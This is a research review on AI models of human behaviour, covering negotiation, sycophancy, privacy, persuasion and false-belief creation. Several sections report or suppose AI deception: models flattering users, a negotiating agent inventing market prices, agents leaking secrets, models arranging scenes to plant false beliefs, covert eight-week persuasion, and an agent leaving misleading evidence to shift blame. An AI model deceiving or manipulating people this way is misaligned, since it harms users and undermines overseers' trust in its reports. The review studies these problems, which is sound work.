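The networks learn whichever traits improve the predictions, so nobody has to label the traits. Knowing them helps the planner because the same rule affects agents differently. For example, a tax may discourage a skilled builder but hardly affect someone who builds little.

The researchers tested SWM-AP on placing five facilities for eight agents, grouping four agents into teams, and setting taxes for four agents that gathered materials and built houses. In the first two tasks, it needed less practice and earned a higher total reward than the methods they compared it with. In the tax task, it matched PPO, a standard method without a world model, on output and distributed income more equally. MBPO, a planner whose world model ignored individual traits, increased equality only by giving up much of the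 output.

This comes closer than a poll does to forecasting how a group will respond to a chosen action, because the planner sets the rule and then sees what happens. But all the agents were artificial, and a group of four taxpayers is very different from a country. The mathematical argument for the method also assumes that an agent with a given trait always follows the same strategy. The simulated taxpayers kept learning, as real ones do when they discover a loophole, so the argument doesn't cover the good result in that task.

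### Exploring without predicting

Defenders of social simulation say that it can be useful without predicting particular events. The South Korean study uses its simulation to study political bias in language models, and presents its election results as a check on the simulation, not as a substitute for polls. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which ran a simulation with 19,235 agents, says that claims about real causal effects need outside validation. Granovetter's model supports the defenders' view. It has never predicted which crowd will riot, but it explains how two similar crowds can behave very differently, and it shows why researchers should measure the spread of people's thresholds as well as the average.

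The comparison only partly supports simulations with language models, because anyone can read the rule in Granovetter's model and work out why the riot stopped. A language model's rule is hidden in the network and may depend on how the researcher formatted the characters. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' agents produced a realistic curve by the wrong rules, so a researcher who used them to explain human cooperation would have learned something false. Researchers exploring mechanisms therefore need evidence that the mechanism is right, which an accurate total does not provide. Ye and colleagues recommend at least repeating a simulation with different wordings, models and designs, and claiming only the results that hold across them. This removes results that depend on an arbitrary choice, but not errors that all the models share.

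A more modest use of simulations is to choose which experiments to run on people. Park and colleagues' simulations ranked the effects in five experiments almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, though five experiments is a small sample. They also exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9 even when they used interviews and surveys. The number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on such an estimate would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

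## Does predicting people better make an agent serve them better?

An agent's social world model benefits a user only if the model is accurate, the agent acts on it, and the agent uses it for the user's good. Suppose an assistant arranges a meeting for Ana. It may wrongly predict that she likes early starts. It may correctly predict that she hates them but still accept eight o'clock because the other side proposed it. Or it may correctly predict that she gives in whenever somebody mentions a deadline, and invent one to sell her a subscription. Testing the assistant with questions about Ana's mental states could reveal the first failure, but not the other two.

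### Higher test scores, little help for users

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four methods meant to improve theory of mind also helped users. They applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. One prompt told the model to anticipate what the user might need next, and another to consider what the user already knew. The other two methods trained the model on stories about beliefs, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning, which the researchers could use only on Llama. The models then talked to simulated users in nine tasks, covering mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding, document editing and counselling.

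No method produced a statistically significant gain outside counselling. That is unsurprising for physics, where a wrong answer usually comes from not knowing the physics. In counselling, both prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating on one set of conversations from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama's results show how loosely the test scores and the benefits were connected:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Sally-Anne stories | School subjects | Emotional support rating | Ranked first by people |
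|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.5% | 71.4% | 7.45 | 19.2% |
| Prompt about the user's knowledge | 58.0% | 69.9% | 7.53 | 23.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 70.8% | 7.39 | 11.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the story score by 20 points but slightly lowered the rating for emotional support, with the largest drop on ethics. The prompt lowered the story score and raised the emotional support rating, although it also raised the score on a second set of stories.

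The right-hand column comes from a study in which 100 people discussed a problem such as a job crisis and ranked anonymous replies from versions of the same model. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), agreement between their rankings was only 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama, and neither result was statistically significant. Gong and colleagues suggest that the differences between replies were too small to notice, or that people wanted different things from the conversation. In the second case, a method could help some users and annoy others without either effect showing in the average.

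### Knowing what the user wants and giving it away

In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from 2026, the agent receives the user's preferences at the start, so it cannot blame a bad result on having to guess them. In one task it arranges a meeting, with a score for how much the user likes each free slot. The other side's preferences are the exact reverse. In the other task it buys a product, knowing the highest price the user would pay. The outcome score is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user:

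outcome = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, the buyer's agent scores 0.05 for a price of $98 and 0.75 for a price of $70. A separate diligence score measures how often the agent acts as a simple, competent negotiator would, such as by checking the calendar first and conceding only after trying better options.

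The four models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They closed almost every deal, but in the marketplace they captured almost none of the available value. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95 per cent of purchases. The other three bargained diligently but got a poor price in about 90 per cent of purchases. The models did better on calendar tasks, where Gemini scored at least 0.5 on both measures in 90 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 63 per cent. Explicit instructions to consult every source and push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 on calendar tasks and 0.12 on purchases, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

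The marketplace result probably reflects the setup as much as the models. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, and it won even when the buyer was the same model. The seller also made the first offer, always above the buyer's limit. In a later Microsoft study that reused the task with several opponents, GPT-4.1 scored 0.80.

Microsoft also had the other side try to manipulate the agent with tactics including appeals to authority, claims that everyone else had agreed, and hidden instructions. When scheduling meetings, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with such a counterpart, and they then got much worse meeting times. The models refused more often in the marketplace, perhaps because people expect tricks from a seller more than from someone who wants a meeting.

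*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way an agent can misuse what it knows. Before training, a small model acting as a buyer revealed the user's maximum price or budget in 62 per cent of its opening messages. Its average opening offer was 96 per cent of that maximum. Training on the outcome of each deal almost eliminated the leaks, cut the average opening offer to 36 per cent of the maximum and raised the marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.84.

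Telling the untrained model to infer the other side's preferences, choose a move and predict the reaction lowered its average score across four negotiation games from 0.454 to 0.353. Training on GPT-5.2's examples of this reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on the moves alone. Among the trained versions, those that better predicted the other side's next move negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences was only weakly related to performance. The first finding fits the gains from forecasts in Foresee and Act, but it is only a correlation. Accuracy about preferences varied too little (about 63 to 71 per cent) to show much about its effect.

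The trained buyer served its user better, but partly at the seller's expense. It often cited market prices, although the game supplied none, so it invented at least some of them.

### Flattery as a wrong guess about the user

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested their idea that models flatter users because they misread what users want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, they asked models to describe a user's likely state of mind. For questions about personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation".

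The researchers then had models score nine assumptions about each user, such as "wants emotional support", and trained probes to find matching directions in the activations of two Llama models. Weakening the assumption that a user wanted support or validation made the answers less flattering and lowered a general quality score by at most about 10 per cent, whereas adjusting flattery directly could lower the score by more than half. Strengthening "wants objectivity" unexpectedly made the answers vaguer. The changes also did little to stop models agreeing with factual errors, possibly because a model that lacks the right fact cannot supply it.

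Cheng and colleagues argue that models guess wrong because they learn from conversations between people and carry those expectations over to conversations with AI. When a question was worded to invite reassurance, 94 per cent of responses from one group of participants said the asker wanted comfort or validation from another person. A second group imagined putting the same questions to an AI, and they expected comfort or validation in only 58 per cent of responses. For posts asking "am I in the wrong?", the figures were 68 per cent for a person and 54 per cent for an AI.

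However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. One group said what the asker was seeking, and the other said what they would expect to get. A person may want comfort from an AI without expecting any. Even if that difference doesn't matter, 58 per cent is a majority, so a model that always assumed people wanted plain facts would often be wrong too.

### Deciding who should learn what

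Serving one person can also mean keeping information from another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS Wang et al., 2026) gives three to five agents a shared workplace task, and each holds facts that it may announce, may send only in a private message or must keep secret. In one of the 160 scenarios, a manager, a finance agent and a human-resources agent plan layoffs, and the human-resources agent must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

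The overall score combines sharing the right facts, asking for missing ones, speed and privacy, and a failure on any of them pulls it towards zero. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.62. Keeping a running record of what each colleague knew and wanted raised GPT-4o's score from 0.15 to 0.40 and cut its rate of serious privacy violations from 9.2 to 2.7 per cent. Keeping a record of the same length about its own plans raised its score to only 0.33, so note-taking alone does not explain the whole gain.

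The stronger model, GPT-5, benefited less from the record of colleagues' beliefs. Its violation rate was 8.1 per cent without help, 7.6 per cent with the record and 3.8 per cent with a plain checklist for whether a message would leak a secret. The scenarios also spell out what each agent may share, whereas a real assistant would have to work out much of this from office norms.

Asking was the weakest skill for every model, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32. In 79.8 per cent of cases where an agent failed to request a fact it needed, it asked nobody. GPT-4o asked better questions when it kept notes on its own plans than when it tracked its colleagues' beliefs (0.33 against 0.27), perhaps because it could see from the notes what it was missing.

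### Producing a belief on purpose

An agent that can work out how someone came to hold a false belief may also be able to give them one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test by giving the model a belief to create, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model can't talk to Liam and can only move people and objects between rooms, which determines what each character sees. Some goals involve second-order beliefs, and some combine up to three beliefs.

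For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been met and asked the model about the characters' beliefs. The table gives success rates, calculated from the published counts, for the 440 tasks that included a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
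| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of these 2025 models were far better at understanding such situations than at arranging them. GPT-5 did not have this gap and was the only model to beat the human participants. In 74 tasks, it produced the right beliefs after failing the matching questions.

All the models produced true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is a weak one, because a false belief takes more planning when the model has to hide something. The difference may therefore reflect difficulty rather than reluctance to deceive, and it was much smaller for GPT-5. The characters were also easy to fool, since they went wherever the model sent them and never suspected a motive.

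An agent that can predict what people will see and believe can use that ability to inform or mislead them. An assistant could put current flight data where a user will see it, so that the user knows a friend's plane is late. An agent trying to blame another for its own mistake could leave misleading evidence where an investigator would look.

### What makes AI persuasive

Most research on influence is about conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, run by researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In these experiments, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

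Information about the person helped surprisingly little. Giving the model someone's opinions and reasons, or training it on these together with details such as age and party, increased its persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Another method, a social world model in the narrow sense, predicted how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would shift the person's opinion and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points for open models, but much less for leading commercial ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

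A comparison with elite debaters supports the view that volume matters more than insight. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 such debaters, including four world champions. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching.

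Changing people's opinions is different from changing what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Of eight persuasion strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. The two effects were not significantly correlated across strategies, although eight strategies are too few to rule out a correlation. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

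People in these experiments were paid to take part in the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against each participant's position on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. This kind of covert influence looks weak for now, though a small shift across hundreds of millions of users could matter in a close vote.

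### Would a weaker model of people be safer?

The case for limiting partner models is that they can be used to help people or to harm them. A system that knows what Ana can see, what she believes and what worries her can use this to warn her or to fool her. The experiments with Liam and Ava support this, because the same planning produced both true and false beliefs.

The persuasion studies suggest that making a model worse at predicting people would make it only slightly less persuasive. A model can persuade someone by making many claims, some of them false, without having much information about that person. The evidence is weaker for assistants that have years of information about a user, because the personalisation experiments used only a few facts about each person.

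A poor model of people also does harm. Someone who wants to know whether they treated a friend badly gets comfort instead, and loses the chance to apologise. If a user writes that they have stopped sleeping and have never felt better, they may be ill, but an assistant that accepts the cheerful tone will congratulate them. Cheng and colleagues examined eight long transcripts from six people who suffered severe psychological harm during delusional conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed that the user wanted support, company or agreement, while Llama did not. The sample is tiny and cannot show that the assumptions caused the harm, but it shows how a misreading could grow over a long conversation.

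So the better course is to control how a system uses its model of a person. Cheng and colleagues suggest a dashboard that shows users what the system assumes about them and lets them change it. This would also give consent some meaning, because people cannot refuse an inference they never see. But when the researchers asked models to state their assumptions before answering, the answers sometimes became more flattering, so a system should probably let the user correct a stated assumption before acting on it.

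Users cannot detect every misuse themselves. The UK AI Security Institute calls for evaluation standards, openness about how developers train models, and monitoring of persuasive behaviour. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists checks that include testing whether a model refuses to manipulate a simulated user, analysing real chat logs, and running controlled trials with people. Microsoft would hold agents to standards like those for lawyers and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality.

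To be loyal, an agent still has to know what its client wants in the case at hand. *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores an agent higher for winning the best slot, but Microsoft notes that pushing a senior executive too hard could damage a relationship the user values. The assistant can't tell from Ana's scores for each hour of the day whether she would rather give way to her director this time, but it could ask her.

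## What test would show that a model predicts how people respond?

To test whether a model predicts how people respond, researchers have to choose a move, try it on a real person and compare the person's reply with the model's forecast. Jiang and Wang looked for such tests in 113 works published between 1999 and 2026. They found two, and neither involved a language model.

### Three conditions

A single experiment must meet three conditions. First, the system or the experimenter must choose the action, which rules out actions people happened to take in recorded conversations. Second, a real person must respond. Third, the model must use the candidate action to forecast that response, and the researchers must score the forecast against what the person did.

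Many of the tests in earlier sections fail at least one of these criteria. The characters in Menti-Bench are invented, and the agents that used Foresee and Act talked to GPT-4o rather than to people. Carroll and colleagues scored predictions of real people's moves in *Overcooked*, but their predictor received only the state of the game, so the test could not show whether the predictions depended on what the partner was about to do.

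The forecast must use only information the system had when it chose the action. One robot study did not meet this requirement because it predicted people's trust partly from the outcome of the robot's action.

### What 106 evaluations measured

Of the 113 works, 106 report an evaluation that Jiang and Wang could classify. They sorted each work by its main evaluation.

| What the evaluation tests | Works |
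|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| What follows an action in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responds to an assigned action | 9 |

All nine studies in the bottom row come from human-robot interaction or tutoring. Two measured people's responses but did not score a forecast of them. Five offered partial evidence, such as how well a model fit its training data. The two that passed, both of which assigned actions at random, are the trust experiments by Soh and colleagues and a study of an educational game, *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014).

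Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 papers on language models, including those in appendices. Three papers had people take part in an interaction or role-play, and in one of these the system chose its own moves. A fourth, DialToM, scored forecasts against people's replies in recorded conversations. No experiment combined all three conditions: people taking part, a system choosing its own moves, and forecasts scored against people's replies.

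The audit cannot show how rare such tests are in the field as a whole, because Jiang and Wang chose the sample themselves. After assembling it, they widened the written inclusion rule to cover 19 works that did not fit. The change did not add or remove any papers, and the count is still two without those 19. One author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed every classification. The second author regraded only the decisive cases, without seeing the first grades, and identified the same two studies.

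The original search is a bigger weakness because it missed both qualifying studies. Jiang and Wang found them only when they looked for work that might meet their conditions, and they could easily have missed others.

### Recorded and assigned actions

Testing a model on recorded actions is much cheaper than running an experiment. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses 150 recorded negotiations and checks, among other things, whether a model makes the same choice as the person to accept or reject an offer. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares what a simulated user of coding agents writes with what real users wrote in recorded sessions. But a recording cannot show what the same user would have written if the agent had done something else.

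Researchers can use records to estimate P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y when action a followed history h. An assistant choosing its next move needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of Y after history h if the assistant sets the action to a, regardless of what a person would have done in its place.

The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Half of all counterparts are already near agreement and accept the next offer with probability 0.8. The rest accept with probability 0.2. A concession changes neither figure. Negotiators can sense who is close to agreeing, and they concede to 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. In 1,000 negotiations, the records would look like this:

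| | Near agreement | Far from agreement | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 320 of 400 accept | 20 of 100 accept | 340 of 500 (68%) |
| No concession | 80 of 100 accept | 80 of 400 accept | 160 of 500 (32%) |

Acceptance is 36 points higher after a concession, although the true effect is zero. If concessions were assigned by coin flip, both rows would contain 250 people of each kind, and half the people in each row would accept. An assistant that learned from these records would make concessions that don't increase acceptance, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident that they do.

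The records would be enough if the history showed who was near agreement, because acceptance within each column is the same in both rows. Jiang and Wang note that, in general, the history has to capture whatever influenced both the move and the reply, the move has to be well defined, and the data have to include it. A transcript may fail the first requirement if the negotiators relied on tone of voice.

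Records of people talking to each other may not show how people respond to a machine, because the same offer can mean something different when it comes from one. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players in mixed groups shared in the agreement in 88.2 per cent of rounds if they appeared as human and 83.5 per cent if they appeared as AI. Those who appeared as AI also got worse terms when they were included.

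### Better forecasts, worse choices

A model may pass a test of its forecasts and still be a poor guide to action. Mandel and colleagues studied *Refraction*, a game that teaches fractions by having players split laser beams. It has seven sets of levels, each teaching one concept, and a tutoring system decides which set comes next. For about six weeks the game chose at random among the permitted options, and 11,300 players got far enough for it to make at least one such choice.

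The researchers used these data to train models of the players with 5, 10, 15 or 20 hidden states. The more states a model had, the better it predicted what unseen players would do. They then used each model to choose the order of concepts, and estimated the reward from how many concepts players completed. But this estimated reward peaked at 10 states and then fell. Their explanation is that a model can gain accuracy on details that don't matter for the decision. For example, a tea-making robot could become very good at predicting the exact temperature of cool water, when it only needs to know whether the kettle has boiled.

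The researchers estimated the fall in reward from the random data and never tested the larger models' choices on players. The planner was also approximate, so part of the fall may come from how it used those models. They did test the best 10-state policy, in a trial that divided 2,000 players among four ways of ordering the concepts. The policy earned 32 per cent more reward than either a random order or one designed by experts.

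### A negotiation decided by a coin

Jiang and Wang propose, but have not run, an experiment to test a forecast in a negotiation between a system and a person. At one turn, selected by a rule fixed in advance, the system would send one of two complete messages, chosen by a fair coin flip. One message concedes an item, and the other repeats the current offer with a justification. The researchers would record whether the person accepts in the next turn.

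Before the coin toss, three predictors log their forecasts. One sees only the conversation so far, one sees only which message the system will send, and the full model sees both. All three learn from earlier participants and stay fixed during the test. Each receives a Brier score for every reply:

(p − Y)²

Here p is the predicted probability of acceptance, and Y is 1 if the person accepts and 0 if not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the person accepts and 0.49 if not.

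The score also depends on how moves are assigned. In the example with useless concessions, a model trained on the records would predict 0.68 after a concession and 0.32 without one. Its score on new records would average 0.218, better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. If moves were assigned by coin flip, its score would average 0.282, worse than that baseline.

To pass, the full model must beat both the conversation-only predictor and the message-only predictor by more than chance could explain. Beating the first shows that knowing the message helps, and beating the second shows that the model has learned something from the conversation beyond each message's average success.

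Some replies will be missing, and they may differ from the ones received. Since the forecasts are already on file, the researchers can score each missing reply first as an acceptance and then as a refusal. With a conversation-only forecast of 0.5 and a full-model forecast of 0.7, the full model gains 0.16 if the person would have accepted and loses 0.24 if not. Using the worse figure for every missing reply gives a lower bound on the full model's advantage, and using the better one gives an upper bound.

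If the two messages work equally well on everyone, a model that correctly predicts this will fail the test, because it cannot beat the conversation-only predictor. A model could also pass without predicting whom a concession would sway, by adding the same ten points to every forecast for a concession. Requiring models to also beat a fourth predictor that makes this same adjustment would prevent that.

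The study would also have to be very large if the effect is small. Suppose acceptance is close to 50 per cent and the concession raises it by 20 points for everyone. The study would need about 800 participants for even perfect forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of beating the conversation-only predictor. If the concession raised acceptance by five points, it would need about 12,500.

Pham and colleagues' model forecasts replies as probabilities, so it would suit this test. To train it, they saved the state of a conversation and repeated the same action from that point 50 times, which is impossible with a person. But language models supplied the responses, both in training and in the main tests. *Wrong Together* (2026) cites comparisons in which simulated users were more cooperative and less varied in style than people, so a model that predicts simulated users well may not predict people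 well.

### Tests outside the audit

At least one older study outside the audit appears to qualify. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023), a bot was told whether a hotel was good and sent the player one guest's review of it. The player then decided whether to go. Some bots always sent the most positive review, while others chose the review based on the hotel's quality or the player's last decision.

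The researchers trained their models on 210 people who played against six bots and tested them on 35 others who played against six different bots. The best type of network predicted 82.6 per cent of decisions correctly, or 83.6 per cent after further training on simulated players. The reviews were selected by fixed rules rather than at random, but the researchers knew those rules and had the full history, so hidden influences are less of a concern than in records of human negotiators. The data cover only players who eventually beat all six bots, and these players were probably more persistent than most.

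*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) tested a language model on games that did not exist when the researchers designed its instructions. They told copies of GPT-4o to reason about an opponent to different depths, and preregistered the study. They then drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320 and had 4,500 people each play one. On average, the instructed copies assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the moves people made as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic solution did. The study meets the three conditions if setting the rules of a game counts as an action, but it does not test predictions of how someone will reply to a partner's particular move.

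The most demanding recent test gave a discouraging result. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used two randomised trials, in Sweden and Ghana, of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. Official records showed who got vaccinated. The researchers asked GPT-4o and four open models to estimate each participant's probability of vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. After training on related studies, the four open models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

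Training on a fifth of the trial's own participants brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. In Sweden it also reduced the error for individuals by 15 to 17 per cent compared with predicting their group's average. But a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well, and the predicted effects of the interventions were no more accurate than a forecast of no effect. Missing a five-point effect changes a model's Brier score by only about 0.002. All five models are well behind the current frontier, so stronger ones might do better.

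Batistoni and colleagues' models could match behaviour without predicting what would change it, and a much larger study found the same problem. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes. How closely the simulated answers matched real ones in a country was almost unrelated to how well the simulation estimated the interventions' effects there (a correlation of 0.10). Choosing the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention made the effect estimates less accurate in eight of nine cases.

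Forecasts of average effects can still be useful. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), models read the plans of economic studies and forecast results that appeared only after the models' training data ended. The errors were small across 3,068 results from 39 papers, but this is less impressive if most of the effects were close to zero, so the comparison with simple benchmarks matters more than the size of the errors. An assistant also cannot tell from an average how Ben will take a message from Ana.

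### Longer interactions, relationships and norms

Most of these tests score one response at a time. Even in the ten-round hotel game, the models had the record of all earlier rounds when they predicted each decision. An assistant that plans several turns ahead has to predict replies to messages it has not yet sent, and each turn depends on earlier replies. To test this, researchers would log a forecast of the whole exchange at the start and score it at the end.

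The number of possible exchanges grows quickly with the number of turns. Choosing between two messages at each of ten turns gives 1,024 possible sequences, so a study with 2,000 participants would have about two people for each. *Refraction* had only six choices and 560 permitted orders, but its 11,300 players would have averaged only about 20 per order even if nobody had quit. Mandel and colleagues warn that evaluating fixed plans over long interactions would take a very large amount of randomised data. Testing a few complete strategies would be more practical than testing every combination of messages.

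Relationships are harder to test because nobody can reset them. A study could follow people who use an assistant for two months, have it miss a small deadline in the second week, with an explanation for some people and none for others, and score forecasts of how much they rely on it in the eighth week. People who lose trust completely are the most likely to drop out, so the bounds for missing replies would matter more than in a single negotiation. This study would cover only trust in a machine. To test a forecast of how Ben responds to a note from Ana, researchers would have to ask Ana to send or withhold the note and then observe Ben.

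To test predictions about norms, the researchers have to assign actions to whole groups, because members who hear about a change will tell the others. The anonymous survey about phones in meetings could become such a test if the manager read the results aloud in randomly chosen teams. A model would forecast how many people in each team start using their phones.

The number of teams would then matter far more than the number of people. Batistoni and colleagues make this point about the trial in Ghana, where everyone in a village received the same treatment and people in the same village tended to make the same choice. If members of a team were as alike as those villagers, 200 people in 20 teams would provide about as much information as 29 independent people. The model also has to be tested on teams that were not in its training data. In Ghana, the models trained on part of the trial had mostly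 learned the names of the villages that vaccinated, which was of little use elsewhere.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated groups with real ones that discussed foreign-policy decisions. The simulations got the direction of an effect right in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, so they may have been in the model's training data.

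### What researchers may do to people

Jiang and Wang would tell participants about both messages before they agree to take part. This respects their choice, but someone who knows a concession may be coming might hold out for it. Keeping the messages secret would make the negotiation more natural, but it would require some deception, which researchers would have to keep mild and explain afterwards.

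Assigning actions at random is easiest to justify when nobody knows which is better. In *Refraction*, the experts' order did no better than a random one, so players probably lost nothing by taking part. Where the stakes are higher, as in medicine, Mandel and colleagues consider it undesirable to try many approaches on people. They recommend comparing the options on existing data first, then running only the most promising. A crisis line could randomise between two replies that its counsellors already consider good, but not between a good reply and one they expect to upset the caller.

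Consent is harder to obtain outside a laboratory. Ana might let her assistant test two versions of an email, but Ben, who receives one of them, has not agreed to take part. In an experiment on a team's norms, one member cannot consent for the others, and a norm that the researchers weaken may not recover after the experiment ends.

Some of the most informative tests would be unethical. Researchers could not assign people to face real threats, serious broken promises or invented emergencies to test whether a model predicts who would give in, although those predictions would be the most useful for manipulation. They would have to rely on milder versions or on records of what people have already done to one another. In those records, the person making a threat usually chose a target who seemed likely to yield.
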